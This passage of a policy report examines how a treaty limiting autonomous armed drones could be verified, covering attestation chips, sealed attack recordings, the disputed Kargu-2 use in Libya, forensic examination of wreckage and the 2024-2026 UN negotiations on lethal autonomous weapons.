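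Finally, the states would have to agree on when inspectors may send challenges. A rival that could challenge any drone at any time would learn how many drones were switched on, and perhaps that a base was preparing an attack, so the owner would want advance notice. But 500 crews, each restoring one drone a minute, could restore 10,000 altered drones in 20 minutes, well within an hour's notice. Inspectors could catch the alterations only if the drones had to answer before the crews could undo them.

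### When the owner is the attacker

Most protected chips are meant to resist thieves and hackers. In arms control, the most likely attacker is the state that owns the drone, which has laboratories, plenty of time and as many identical chips as it wants to practise on. Birkholz and colleagues note that physical possession makes several attacks possible, so a verifier might trust devices on its own premises but not those owned by others. By that reasoning, a state might not trust attestation from a rival's drone.

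An attacker could open the chip's packaging and examine the circuits, disturb its power supply or clock to cause errors, or infer a secret from its power use or radio emissions. The chip's software may also contain exploitable mistakes. Academic researchers have repeatedly extracted keys from commercial protected processors, and a weapons laboratory could presumably do at least as well.

An owner who extracts a chip's private key can sign any report with it, and inspectors cannot tell a forged report from a genuine one by checking its signature. Giving each drone its own key limits the damage if extracting a key takes a specialist a week, because forging reports for 1,000 drones would then take 1,000 weeks of work. Separate keys help much less if one flaw lets the owner read every key with a short program.

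The owner might also ignore the chip's reports instead of tampering with the chip. In the test by Nikou and colleagues, the program that judged the roadside computer's software ran on that same computer. They acknowledge that an attacker who took over the computer could suppress a bad result, because the chip can protect a report but cannot make anyone act on it. A rival government would keep its verifier on its own territory, where the owner could not suppress the result, but the rival could not use that result to stop a launch.

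### Proving a setting without revealing it

An accurate attestation report can still expose secrets. Birkholz and colleagues warn that knowing which firmware a device runs can help an attacker find its weaknesses. To limit this risk, a neutral organisation could read the report and tell the rival only whether the weapon passed the check. Birkholz and colleagues compare this arrangement to a passport, which lets a border official rely on another authority's check. Both states would have to trust the organisation with information about their weapons.

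A zero-knowledge proof could make the neutral organisation unnecessary. It is a mathematical proof that convinces someone that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Suppose the chip signs a hash *h* of the parameters *P* and a secret random number *s*. The owner could then prove that it knows a *P* and an *s* for which

H(*P*, *s*) = *h* and *P*[link loss] ∈ {hold, return, land}

Like an information barrier, the proof would tell the inspectors only that the setting is on the permitted list.

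The computation a proof requires depends mostly on how much hashing it has to cover. SHA-256 processes data in 64-byte blocks, and in widely used proof systems each block takes roughly 27,000 simple equations. A two-megabyte firmware file contains about 33,000 blocks, so it takes nearly 900 million equations. A proof about a single parameter can require far less. If the chip hashes 1,024 parameters in pairs, then hashes the results in pairs until one hash remains, the proof has to cover only the ten hashes leading from that parameter to the final hash, which take about 540,000 equations.

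At an illustrative speed of 500,000 equations a second for a good desktop computer, the parameter proof would take about a second to generate and the firmware proof about half an hour. Newer proof systems can be considerably faster. Inspectors could check either proof in well under a second. Since the firmware proof takes so much longer to generate, it would make sense to show inspectors the firmware's hash and use the zero-knowledge proof only for the settings.

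Proving what a neural network computed takes far longer. zkLLM, a system that Sun, Li and Zhang presented in 2024, took up to 15 minutes to prove one run of a language model with 13 billion parameters. A drone's vision model would be much smaller, and proof methods have probably become faster since. But such a proof covers the network's response to only one input, so it would not show that the network never mistakes a bus for the truck its operator selected.

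Zero-knowledge proofs also depend on the chip. An owner could produce a valid proof about a parameter file that the drone does not use, and only the chip's signature connects the file to the drone. If both states already trust the chip, a simpler design would have it read the setting and sign the word "permitted". Zero-knowledge proofs are more useful when the chip is an ordinary commercial part that can sign a hash but cannot check the settings behind it.

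### Six layers built for data centres

The most detailed recent plans for verifying AI agreements concern the training and large-scale use of AI models. Baker and colleagues interviewed 18 experts and reviewed earlier proposals for overseeing thousands of AI chips running for several months. They propose six ways to check compliance, which they call layers. Each could work largely on its own, so a state that defeated one would still have to defeat the others. Their report does not cover armed drones, but the right-hand column of the table considers how each layer might apply to one.

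| Layer | In a data centre | On an armed drone |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in AI chips | Chips keep a trace of what they ran | Could report settings, if both states trusted the chip |
| Network taps | Devices copy the data passing between chips and compare it with the declared work | Could record commands to the weapon, but a small drone may do everything on one chip |
| Analogue sensors | Power use helps to show whether the owner has declared all the computing | Little use, since a changed parameter needs no extra power |
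| Whistleblower programmes | Staff report violations | Could work the same way |
| Interviews | Inspectors look for inconsistent accounts | Possible, but soldiers may be under orders not to talk |
| National intelligence | Spying and intercepted communications | States already do this |

The first three layers are not ready even for data centres. Baker and colleagues expect that states could circumvent them until researchers make substantial progress, and many of the devices do not yet exist. The layers that rely on people could start sooner, although nobody knows how well they would work.

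Data centres are also physically easier to monitor than drones, because thousands of chips need a large building and a great deal of electricity, and they stay in one place. Inspectors who find a violation after a month may still be in time to stop a three-month training run, whereas a drone can complete its attack within minutes. Baker and colleagues also want states to look for undeclared data centres. This is hard, but finding undeclared drones would be harder, because a warehouse of them could be almost anywhere. A data centre's power use, which meters can measure, is at least something like the physical signature that Fujimoto and Benz found missing in AI.

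Whistleblowers may be the most useful of the six for drones, depending on how the owner changes the settings. Suppose each person who knows about a violation has an independent 1 per cent chance of reporting it. If 200 crew members alter the drones by hand, the chance that somebody reports it is 87 per cent. If five engineers put the change into a routine update, the chance is only 5 per cent. An agreement could therefore require many people to take part in any change to the link-loss settings, which would also slow the change down.

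### The minutes after a check

A report made before launch describes the drone only at the moment of measurement. Birkholz and colleagues accept that a device's state might change immediately afterwards. On an ArduPilot drone, the operator could take off with a compliant setting and change it by radio a minute later. Researchers are still studying how quickly such evidence loses its value. *Predictable and Scalable Remote Attestation*, a 2025 slide deck by Alexander, Petz and colleagues, lists a theory of evidence over time among the project's aims.

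Repeating the measurement in flight would shorten the gap. Nikou and colleagues studied a system that turns a traffic light green for an approaching emergency vehicle. They simulated the vehicle's approach but used a real protected chip to check the roadside computer. For the light to change, the computer's software had to pass the check, the evidence had to be recent enough, and the decision had to arrive before the vehicle did. The system refreshed its evidence every two seconds, during which a vehicle travelling at 110 kilometres an hour covers 61 metres. They examined 60 combinations of distance, speed and evidence age, and the conditions held in 46. When they lengthened the interval to ten seconds, the conditions held in only 24.

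Even continuous measurement of the stored files can miss a change in behaviour. *Privadome* (2022), a design for protecting people's privacy from delivery drones, notes that an attacker can exploit an unknown flaw to make a running program behave differently from the version that passed the check. A weapon's owner could plant such a flaw and use it in wartime, and the hash of the stored program would still match. Joia Neto, Chinea Perez and colleagues write in *Extending Layered Attestation into ARM Application Run-Times* (2026) that current phones and similar devices offer strong checks when a program loads but little support for checking it while it runs. Their prototype sets up a protected area inside the running program, with roughly 10 to 50 times less overhead than doing the same work in a separate process.

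Other researchers record what the autopilot does while it flies. *ARI* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of an attacker who takes over a drone's sound-processing code and uses it to drop a package in mid-air. To detect this, a verifier needs to know which instructions led to the release. But a full record of ArduPilot's helicopter software would have to include more than 3.1 million events every second, which would slow the software so much that the drone could not fly. ARI isolates the critical parts of the program and records only those in detail. *ARTO* (Zhao, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that runs quick checks on the vehicle and fuller ones on a remote computer, and reports that it stays within an autopilot's time limits.

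*UAV Resilience Against Stealthy Attacks* takes a less demanding approach, checking the messages between the drone and its ground station. This can stop a harmful command, but it doesn't show which firmware the drone is running. *Enforcing MAVLink Safety & Security Properties Via Refined Multiparty Session Types* (2025) also found that checking messages adds little delay in absolute terms, although the increase was large relative to the simulation's very short delays.

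| System | What it checks | Reported cost |
|---|---|---|
| Nikou and colleagues | Software on a roadside computer | Typically 20 milliseconds for the attestation step and 420 for the whole decision |
| *UAV Resilience Against Stealthy Attacks* | Messages to and from a drone | About 0.25 milliseconds and 14 megabytes of memory |
| Earlier method, as tested by Wang and colleagues | Every step in the program's path | 522% overhead |
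| ARI | The path through critical parts only | 10.7% overhead on ArduPilot |

This overhead looks manageable for a military drone, though start-up checks need care. *A Runtime Decentralized Attestation and Coordinated Repair Framework for Securing Automotive ECUs* (2026) reports that car controllers typically have to start within 50 to 100 milliseconds, which is too little time to check their entire firmware. A drone on the ground can wait longer, but its autopilot may restart in flight after a brief power failure. If the autopilot then spent three seconds hashing its firmware, a quadcopter would fall about 44 metres.

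The research is less reassuring about cases where the drone's own manufacturer or owner might tamper with it. Wang and colleagues assume that the attacker cannot bypass the code that records events, which is reasonable if the attacker is a hacker but not if it is the manufacturer. Cofer, Amundson and colleagues (2022), in *Cyber Assured Systems Engineering at Scale*, built a surveillance drone that sends a random challenge to its ground station and accepts commands only if the station's software passes, but the same owner controls both the drone and the station.

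*Privaros* (2020) describes the closest civilian parallel to an arms-control check. A delivery drone proves to an aviation authority, or to the operator of the airspace it wants to enter, that it started with unaltered software, and it lists the applications it has launched since. A delivery company has a reason to cooperate because the authority can refuse it entry. That incentive would probably be missing in war, since an army is unlikely to seek its enemy's permission to enter.

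### No answer from a jammed drone

A drone that has lost all contact cannot receive a challenge or send a reply, so inspectors cannot check its fallback setting remotely just when that setting takes effect. The state requesting the check may itself be jamming the link. If a treaty treated silence as a breach, a state could jam a rival's drones to make the rival appear to cheat. If the treaty excused silence, a state that was cheating could switch off its drone's transmitter and blame interference.

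Researchers have designed ways for drones in a swarm to pass reports through one another. *A Comprehensive Survey of Unmanned Aerial Systems' Risks and Mitigation Strategies* (2025) describes one scheme for checking whole swarms and another for networks whose members keep moving. Either might help if a drone lost contact with its ground station but could still reach its neighbours. Neither would work against a jammer strong enough to cut the links between drones as well.

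Designers could also make the weapon depend on regular approval. Birkholz and colleagues describe a watchdog, a protected timer that restarts a computer if it stops receiving fresh reports that the computer is healthy. A drone's fuze timer or firing circuit could depend on fresh reports in the same way. If the rival issued the approvals, it could disarm the drone by withholding them, which no army would accept. If the owner issued them, the rival would have to trust the owner again.

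The drone could instead keep signed records and deliver them later. Carpent, Rattanavipanon and Tsudik (2017), in *ERASMUS*, designed this for devices that work unattended. At scheduled times, a protected part of the device hashes its memory and stores

*M*<sub>t</sub> = ⟨*t*, H(mem<sub>t</sub>), MAC<sub>K</sub>(*t*, H(mem<sub>t</sub>))⟩

where *t* is the time, mem<sub>t</sub> is the content of the memory at that time, and MAC<sub>K</sub> is an authentication code that nobody can calculate without the secret key *K*. The records can sit in ordinary memory, because malicious software could delete them but could not forge replacements, and the verifier would notice the gap. The device also needs a clock that its software cannot reset. In the original design, the verifier holds the same key, so a rival government could forge evidence of a breach. Carpent and colleagues say that a public-key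 signature would also work, at a higher cost, and rivals would need that version.

At one record a minute, a 40-minute flight would produce 40 records. If the crew switched to a forbidden setting for 20 seconds without knowing when the next record was due, the chance of a record during that time would be one in three. If they knew the schedule, they could avoid every record. Carpent and colleagues therefore suggest irregular intervals.

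Inspectors can read the records only if the drone comes back and its owner hands them over. That might work for peacetime patrols, where a neighbouring state could ask to see the log after a suspicious flight, but a one-way attack drone usually destroys its chip along with its target.

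## Establishing after an attack whether a human chose the target

After-the-fact verification means using the evidence that survives an attack to establish whether a human chose the target. When the attack destroys the drone's own records, other evidence can survive, including the operator's recordings, the wreckage and witness accounts. The best-known dispute over this question began in Libya in 2020 and remains unresolved.

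### The Kargu-2 in Libya

The Kargu-2 is a four-rotor drone weighing about 7 kilograms that dives on its target and explodes. STM, a Turkish state-owned company, makes it. An operator can fly it by hand, or its software can steer it by analysing images from its camera. Turkey supplied it to forces of the Government of National Accord in Tripoli, which began an offensive in March 2020 against the troops of a rival commander, Khalifa Haftar.

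The UN Panel of Experts on Libya (2021), which investigated breaches of the arms embargo on the country, reported that armed drones "or the lethal autonomous weapons systems such as the STM Kargu-2" had hunted down Haftar's retreating troops and supply convoys. The Panel added that the autonomous weapons were programmed to attack "without requiring data connectivity between the operator and the munition".

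The Panel claimed less than newspapers did when they took this to mean that robots might have hunted people on their own for the first time. The word "or" leaves open which aircraft carried out the attacks. A weapon that doesn't require a link may still have one, so the remark about programming describes what the weapon could do or how it was set, not how it was used. The passage gives no date, place or victim for any autonomous attack. The phrase "significant casualties" describes losses among Haftar's air-defence systems, though The Verge, a technology news site, took it to mean his troops. The Lieber Institute's *The Kargu-2 Autonomous Attack Drone* (2021), a legal analysis, points out that the Panel did not say for certain that such weapons had killed anyone.

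The Panel's evidence is hard to assess. One footnote covers its whole account of the fighting. It lists confidential military sources, reports from the UN mission, two published studies, the Panel's own analysis and social media commentary, but does not show which of these supported the claim about programming. The Panel identified the delivery of the Kargu-2 on 27 May 2020, two months after the offensive began. It had identified another Turkish drone, the Anka, with more than 80 per cent confidence from pictures of wreckage, but such pictures show a drone's model, not its settings. The French military website Theatrum Belli noted that the war and the pandemic had forced the Panel to work mostly from a distance. It argued that without equipment to intercept the drones' radio signals, the Panel could hardly have known that they were flying without an operator.

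Turkey and the manufacturer, STM, denied the story. According to TurDef's *Demir Denies UN Report*, Ismail Demir, the head of Turkey's defence industry agency, said that the Turkish armed forces had a clear procedure for giving the final order, which ruled out such an attack. His answer covered Turkish procedures, but the Panel had described an offensive by Libyan forces with Turkish support. *Verifying Who Pulled the Trigger* (Kallenborn, 2025) adds that Demir acknowledged Turkish drones could have the technology. The EurAsian Times reported that STM's chief executive insisted an operator had to press a button, although STM had advertised machine-learning software that worked against vehicles and people.

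Analysts could not resolve the contradiction. Rešlová's teaching case for the Red Cross, *Libya, The Use of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*, reprints The Verge's interviews with two of them. Jack McDonald of King's College London accepted that the Kargu-2 could be used autonomously but said we don't know whether it was. The same fighting involved howitzers and long-range missiles, which made it harder to attribute casualties to any one weapon. Zachary Kallenborn, a researcher on drone warfare, thought the Panel had "heavily" implied autonomous use, but he said a Kargu-2 attacking autonomously would look exactly like one under manual control.

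More facts about the Libya strike might not have settled whether the drone was an autonomous weapon. According to UNIDIR's *Libya's UAV Strike Should Galvanize Efforts to Do Something About Autonomous Weapons*, a drone that only locked on to a moving object would resemble a heat-seeking missile, while one that could distinguish between kinds of target would meet most definitions of an autonomous weapon. A narrower question, such as whether an operator chose a particular convoy, would have avoided most of that difficulty. A recording of the operator's screen could have answered it, but Turkey and STM responded with statements instead.

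### Sealing a record of each attack

Eight years earlier, Gubrud and Altmann (2013) had proposed that armed forces keep this kind of recording. They wrote *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention* for the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, a group of academics who want limits on robotic weapons. They considered software inspection too intrusive and too easy to defeat. The treaty they proposed would let states keep remotely controlled weapons but require evidence of a human decision each time one fired.

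The operator's console and the weapon would each contain a "glass box", a recorder whose hardware and software everyone could examine. In a hypothetical example, state A's drone fires a missile at a truck near the border with state B.

1. At 14:02:07 the operator marks the truck on the screen, and at 14:02:15 presses the firing button. The console records the picture on the screen, the commands, and a video of the operator's hands. It also records codes identifying the operator and the responsible commander, which come from physical keys that the weapon needs in order to work.
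2. The console's glass box stores a hash of this record with the time of the firing command. Gubrud and Altmann call the pair a "use of force identifier".
3. The drone's glass box detects the launch at 14:02:16 and stores that time with a hash of the drone's own data. The console then sends its identifier over the link, and the drone's box stores that too.
4. State A keeps the full records. On their next routine visit, inspectors from the treaty's organisation copy the hashes and times, and check that both boxes work.
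5. State B complains that the missile came too soon after the truck appeared for a human to have decided.
6. Some months later, when the record no longer matters to the fighting, the organisation asks A for it.
7. The organisation hashes what A hands over. A match shows that nobody has altered the record since the box sealed it. Experts then check that the command came before the launch, and watch the video to see whether the operator marked the truck that the missile hit.

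In this case they would find that a person looked at the truck for eight seconds and then ordered the attack. If the drone's box had instead recorded a launch at 14:02:13, two seconds before the command, A would have to explain why the launch came first.

Altmann returned to the scheme in 2024 and suggested that the delay before disclosure could be months, though probably not much longer than a year. The organisation could choose which attacks to examine at random or in response to complaints. The hashes would need little storage, since a million attacks would produce two million of them, which fit into about 64 megabytes. Anyone who stole them would learn nothing about the attacks. If each recording lasted ten minutes, one person would need 19 years without a break to review a million, so the organisation could examine only a small share.

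The delay protects A's plans, but the video would still reveal the quality of A's cameras, which may stay in service for decades. A could not blur the video, because it would no longer match the hash. Gubrud and Altmann expected a state to disclose selected details. The glass box would therefore have to hash the video, the commands and the identities separately, so that A could show one part and withhold another.

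A hash also proves only that the record existed by the time the hash left A's control. If inspectors collect the hashes once a month, A has up to a month to fake a record and replace its hash, with only the tamper-resistance of the glass box to prevent it. Altmann also suggested sending the hashes to the organisation over a secure channel, which could cut that month to minutes.

### A target chosen before contact ended

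The 2013 scheme does not handle link loss. The console sends its identifier to the drone immediately after the attack, and finding the identifier in the drone's box shows that the two were in contact. If a drone lost its link and then finished an attack its operator had ordered, it would never receive the identifier, and its box would look the same as that of a drone that had found its own target.

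To close the gap, the glass box would have to seal the choice of target as well as the order to fire. When the operator marks a truck, the console would hash the record at once and send the identifier to the drone. The drone would reply with a signed receipt containing a hash of its own picture of the truck. Without the receipt, nobody could tell whether the selection had reached the drone before the jamming started.

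Let *s* be the time when the console gets the receipt, *l* the time of the last valid signal between drone and operator, and *a* the time of the attack. The attack keeps to a rule like the Pentagon's 2012 clause if

*s* ≤ *l* < *a* and the target hit is the target selected.

Establishing when events happened is the easy part. An ordinary quartz clock that drifts by 20 parts in a million is off by only about a twentieth of a second after a 40-minute flight, so records from two clocks that agree at launch will still show the correct order of events unless the events are almost simultaneous.

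It is harder to show that the drone hit the truck its operator selected. Suppose there are 20 similar trucks in the area. A drone with a good tracker hits the selected truck 90 per cent of the time, while a drone that chooses its own target hits that truck only by chance, 5 per cent of the time. A match between the truck selected and the truck hit is then 18 times as likely with the first drone. With only two trucks, a match is much weaker evidence that a human chose the target, because a drone choosing its own target would hit the selected truck half the time.

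One mismatch proves little, since even the good tracker fails in one attack out of ten, but several mismatches are much stronger evidence. Assuming the errors are independent, drones that keep to the rule would hit the wrong truck in three or more of five attacks less than 1 per cent of the time, while drones that hunt would do so almost every time. The organisation would therefore learn more by requesting records of several attacks than by arguing over a single one.

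All of this depends on how specific the selection is. If an operator may select every vehicle on a road, any vehicle the drone hits there will match the selection. The treaty would need to require the record to single out one object, or a small number that the operator could see at the time.

### A destroyed drone, a false operator and a refusal

One-way attack drones are the hardest case, because the warhead destroys the drone's glass box. Altmann proposes that such a weapon send its data to the control station immediately before the attack, and that the station compute and store both hashes. This requires a working link. A drone jammed 800 metres from its truck, as in the earlier example, would leave no record of its last 29 seconds, when its tracker is most likely to have switched to another object.

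A stronger recorder would not help much. The crash-proof recorder in an airliner weighs 4 or 5 kilograms, more than half the weight of a Kargu-2, and the enemy would find it first. Armies often send a second drone to film an attack, and the treaty could require them to seal that film too. Without it, the organisation would have only the selection record and whatever remained at the scene. If the record shows a truck and the wreck is that truck, the evidence that a human chose the target is fairly good. If the wreck is a bus, the organisation could not tell whether the drone had made a tracking error or had been free to choose its own target.

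Forgery is a more general weakness. Gubrud and Altmann concede that it is hard to prove that a particular person gave a command. The hash prevents A from inventing an operator after a complaint, but A could still invent one in advance. The drone's software could pick a target and send it to the console, where a second program would return a "selection" within milliseconds while a soldier sat with one hand on the controls. Every hash and time in the record would be correct even though the soldier had not chosen the target.

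An implausible workload might reveal that records of human decisions were forged. Altmann lists two warning signs: reactions that are too fast for a human, and a swarm that splits into more independent groups than a realistic number of operators could control. Inspectors could also compare the number of attacks with the number of operators named in the records. If 20 people supposedly carried out 500 attacks in ten minutes, each had an average of 24 seconds per attack, and the organisation could ask to interview them. A state that forged records but attacked at a believable pace would probably escape detection, but it would give up much of the speed that makes autonomous weapons attractive.

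A state could also cheat with real operators. Before a drone lost contact, its operator could select each of 50 vehicles in turn, and the state could later disclose only the selection that matched the wreck. Numbering each drone's selections would prevent this if the organisation always received the whole series.

An operator might approve whatever the software proposes without really looking. Gubrud and Altmann saw this problem in the Pentagon's 2012 directive, which relied on operators to "select" targets but didn't make clear whether someone with only one candidate on the screen could simply say "Go". They wanted selecting and attacking to be separate, unmistakable actions, and they wanted a commander who could judge the target without relying on a machine's assessment. A recording of how long an operator looked at the screen can't show whether they were thinking about what they saw.

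Finally, A might refuse to hand over the record. The organisation would already have the hash, so A could not claim that no record existed, but it could say that shellfire had destroyed the server or that the video would reveal a secret sensor. Storing copies in two places would weaken the first excuse, and disclosing only parts of the record would weaken the second. Random requests would also help, because a state that answered 49 requests and refused only the one about a disputed attack would look guilty. The treaty could also count an unexplained refusal as a breach.

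A finding that a state failed to cooperate is a poor substitute for the record of the attack. The UN Panel of Experts on Libya found Turkey, Jordan and the United Arab Emirates in repeated breach of a Security Council resolution because they gave inadequate answers, or none, to its questions about arms supplies. The finding documented their non-cooperation, but the Panel still did not get the information it had requested.

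### What a wreck can show

An investigator who has the drone depends less on its owner. Kallenborn argues that arms control has focused on production because nuclear, chemical and biological weapons need special materials and skills, whereas a simple autonomous weapon needs only basic programming. He would look instead for evidence during and after combat. Russia and Ukraine have each built and fielded more than a million drones and lose them in huge numbers, so investigators would have many to examine. Kallenborn and Plichta made a wider case for drone forensics in the *RUSI Journal*, a British defence publication.

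A recovered drone may contain flight logs, altitude data, pictures and video. Investigators can trace its parts, as Conflict Armament Research already does, and reverse-engineer its hardware and software. Kallenborn suggests combining the results with other evidence, such as intercepted orders, military doctrine, and signs that a mass of drones adapted to events faster than people could direct it. He notes that drones following pre-programmed routes can also look coordinated, although they are of little concern in arms control.

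In a drone's wreckage, investigators find more evidence of what the drone was able to do than of what it did.

| Finding | Capability | Use |
|---|---|---|
| No receiver for commands | Nobody could direct it after launch | It flew without an operator, but somebody may have chosen the target before launch |
| No processor able to analyse pictures | It could not recognise targets by sight | It did not hunt by sight |
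| AI chip and recognition software | It may have been able to hunt | Nothing |
| Link-loss setting of "continue" | It could fly on without contact | Nothing, unless the link failed |
| Log showing link loss, then a new target | It could hunt | It did hunt |

Kallenborn considers a missing receiver strong evidence that a drone operated autonomously. But a drone without a radio may have received commands through a fibre-optic cable, and one sent to hit a fixed building needs no further orders after launch. He also considers a missing AI chip strong evidence that a drone lacked autonomous capabilities. This inference is weaker than he suggests, because a drone can find and attack targets on its own without such a chip.

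In June 2025, Ukraine's military intelligence agency published an examination of a Russian attack drone, the V2U. It reported that the drone had an Nvidia processor designed for AI and could search for and select targets by itself. This is better evidence than anyone published about the Kargu-2, because the investigators examined the drone itself. However, the finding comes from a government at war with Russia and concerns only what the drone can do. To show that a V2U chose its own target in a particular attack, the agency would need a log from that flight or a recording of its radio traffic.

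Investigators also face practical obstacles. They often have reference copies of the memory and software of commercial drones, but not of military ones, which may also encrypt their data or destroy themselves. UNIDIR warns that even examining the inside of a weapon won't always reveal what it can do.

The drones that investigators recover are also a biased sample. Suppose an army sets 500 drones to land when they lose contact and another 500 to hunt for targets, and a jammer cuts all their links. The enemy recovers 200 of the drones that land but only 10 of those that hunt, because most of the second group explode. It might conclude that about one in 20 was set to hunt, when the true share was half.

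### Whether late checks can support a ban

In 2021 the US National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence called arms control of AI-enabled weapons "currently technically unverifiable". Altmann accepts this for checks made in advance but argues that a treaty doesn't need them. The treaty would require a responsible human to control every attack by an uncrewed weapon, with exceptions for close-in defences, instead of forbidding a type of software. Inspectors could then check attacks afterwards without knowing what else the weapon could do. Altmann thinks this would give adequate certainty at negligible extra cost, because armed forces already record their remote-controlled attacks. He thinks the main problem is political will.

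A short reversal time doesn't matter for a check on past use, because a state can't change afterwards whether an operator chose the target. The drawback is that the check comes months after the harm. By Nitze's standard it would fail against a surprise attack, since a war could be over before the organisation requested its first record. It could still deter a state that expected to go on fighting or cared about its reputation. If the organisation examined one attack in 100 at random, a state with 100 forbidden attacks on the list would have a 63 per cent chance of having at least one examined. Kallenborn expects checks after the event to discourage the worst uses of autonomous weapons without stopping their use completely.

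That calculation includes only attacks that appear on the list. Gubrud and Altmann want states to register every remotely operated weapon, but a state could build drones that it never registered, and their attacks would leave no hashes for the organisation to pick from. It would have to work backwards from the damage. For reusable drones, the glass box would help, because a captured drone without one would breach the treaty whatever its software, and investigators could check for the box by opening the drone. One-way drones would not offer the same evidence if their hashes were stored only at the control station, so the treaty would need to require some other physical mark.

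Libya shows that verification after an attack depends heavily on who takes part. Turkey had delivered the Kargu-2 in breach of an arms embargo, and a government doing that would be very unlikely to register the drones with an international organisation first. UNIDIR expects the first users of autonomous weapons to be those who accept unreliable technology and care little about the harm it causes, not the rich states that lead in developing it. Such users, some of them not states, would have little interest in keeping sealed records.

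Altmann admits that nobody has systematically studied how states might cheat, and that weapons that destroy themselves still need their own rules. He proposes simulations first, then joint tests between governments, like the British and Norwegian warhead exercises. States could start without a treaty by depositing hashes of their recordings with a trusted intermediary, who would confirm on request that a recording was genuine. A government facing a false accusation would have good reason to use this service, because it could show the recording to a few investigators without publishing it.

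## The UN talks on autonomous weapons, 2024 to 2026

Sealed recordings, firing circuits and tests that cut the communications link are of little use until governments agree on a rule to check. The obvious place to write one is Geneva, where the 128 parties to the CCW have a Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) on lethal autonomous weapon systems (LAWS). In 2023 they asked the group for "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature", according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). This meant the group would draft the contents of an agreement without deciding whether it would be a treaty.

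The group met for ten days a year from 2024 to 2026, chaired by Robert in den Bosch, a Dutch ambassador. Officially, it adopted its report by consensus on 4 September 2026. According to a United Nations transcript, the chair proposed that day to "stop the clock", and Human Rights Watch reports that the meeting ended in the early hours of 5 September. These transcripts are unofficial and produced by speech-recognition software, so quotations may be slightly inexact.

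### A jammed drone under the December draft

The GGE on LAWS *Rolling text* (2025), a draft dated 18 December, does not mention lost communications, but several of its measures would affect a drone that starts searching for targets when its link fails. Suppose a crew sends a drone to watch a road, with a fallback setting that makes it search for tanks if it loses contact. A jammer cuts the link after five minutes, when the battery has 55 minutes left.

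The draft asks states to restrict how long such a weapon operates, over what area, against which types of target, and how many attacks it makes on its own. The crew could comply by loading a box on the map, a half-hour limit and a description of a tank. The drone could then look for a tank to attack there until the half-hour was up. A cap on the number of attacks would not restrict it further, because a one-way drone can attack only once. A thousand of them launched together could make a thousand attacks with each staying within a limit of one, unless the cap applied to the whole operation.

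States should also ensure that a weapon cannot significantly change its own mission parameters without human intervention. The owner could argue that this still allows the switch from watching to hunting, because the crew loaded both behaviours before launch and so a human had approved the switch in advance. In September 2026, Turkey put a similar reading on record, saying it understood the clause to allow autonomous functions within parameters "previously authorized by a human being". Turkey gave self-protection and navigation as examples, but its wording is not limited to them.

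Under the measure on switching the weapon off, states should ensure that they can deactivate LAWS in a timely manner "and/or" build in a mechanism for self-destruction, self-deactivation or self-neutralisation. Because of the "or", a radio-operated off switch would be enough, even though its signal could not reach a jammed drone. At 100 kilometres an hour, the drone in the example could fly another 90 kilometres before its battery ran out. With "and" alone, every such weapon would need a mechanism that worked without a link. The 1996 mine rules used some of the same terms but also set percentages and deadlines, which made it possible to test a mine against them.

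The draft uses "should" for all these measures. Its firmer prohibitions include weapons that are inherently indiscriminate or whose effects nobody can anticipate and limit. A state could therefore let drones search for and attack targets after losing their communications link if it limited the effects, whereas the Pentagon's 2012 clause ruled this out for semi-autonomous weapons.

The draft leaves all checking to the state that owns the weapon and makes no provision for foreign inspectors. Each state would do its own legal reviews and tests and investigate its own incidents through "effective internal mechanisms". States could voluntarily exchange review practices, subject to national security and commercial secrecy.

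### What the last week took out

Delegates rewrote much of the text in the final session, and several changes make fallback settings harder to check. The table's right-hand column draws on the chair's explanations, delegates' statements and Human Rights Watch's account of the result.

| Subject | December 2025 draft | September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Duration and area | States should limit both | Not among the losses that France or Human Rights Watch listed |
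| Mission parameters | The weapon should not be able to change them significantly by itself | Still under discussion on 4 September; France later called such limits absent |
| Deactivation | Timely deactivation "and/or" a self-acting mechanism | Not among the listed losses |
| Modified weapons | New review if targeting changes significantly | Absent, according to France |
| Making and stockpiling unlawful weapons | States "shall refrain" | The chair deleted the paragraph on 3 September |
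| Traceability | Not mentioned | Restored during 2026, then removed |

What happened to the clause on mission parameters is unclear. Turkey referred to it a few hours before the group adopted the report. About a week later, France told a committee preparing the CCW's Review Conference that limits on a weapon modifying its own mission parameters were among the elements still missing. The group may have removed the clause the night it adopted the report, or kept it in a form that France considered inadequate. Removal fits better with Austria's complaint, at the same committee meeting, that a few delegations had proposed fundamental changes at the last minute. Human Rights Watch (2026) had wanted to keep the clause and, during the final session, asked for assurances that only a human could change a weapon's targets and mission parameters, and for a way to deactivate the weapon.

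The chair explained on 3 September why the paragraph on manufacturing was dropped, according to the meeting transcript, United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026). Some delegations rejected "shall" because it sounded like a treaty, while "should" risked weakening existing obligations. Human Rights Watch reports that the final version also dropped references to design and development. The remaining text is mainly about how armed forces use weapons, so an inspector visiting a factory or depot would find little that could breach it.

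The clause on modified weapons was the most directly relevant to a fallback setting, because changing the setting modifies the weapon. Pakistan argued on 2 September that reviews of modified weapons mattered more for autonomous systems than for any earlier weapon. Russia considered the clause unnecessary because a legal review already implied it. The United States said afterwards that the group had needed more time to agree on when and how states should review modifications. The Pentagon's directive already requires a new review after some substantial changes.

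Traceability means being able to reconstruct how a weapon reached its decision. According to the United Nations transcript of 2 September, Pakistan defended it, along with predictability, reliability and explainability. Its delegate argued that nobody can establish individual responsibility or investigate an attack unless designers build these properties in. Russia responded that it did not understand what the terms meant or how states would apply them, and would not accept them without definitions. That request was fair, because a log of every instruction an autopilot executes and a record of the last target an operator selected could both count as traceability but would cost very different amounts. The group removed the terms without choosing between such meanings.

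Russia also criticized the paragraph on investigating incidents, calling it an attempt to interfere in countries' internal affairs. Pakistan found this objection hard to understand, because the paragraph called only for internal mechanisms and let each state decide how to set them up. The chair first made clear that the duty covered a state's own use of LAWS, then cut the paragraph to what he considered essential.

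The final text also changed the December draft's "human judgement and control" to "control and human judgment". Human Rights Watch wanted "human" attached to both nouns. According to a United Nations transcript, Greece preferred the old order but accepted the new one because the text made clear that humans exercise the control. Italy later said that humans could exercise it "directly or indirectly". An owner could argue that choosing a fallback setting before launch, even one that tells the system to hunt, is indirect control.

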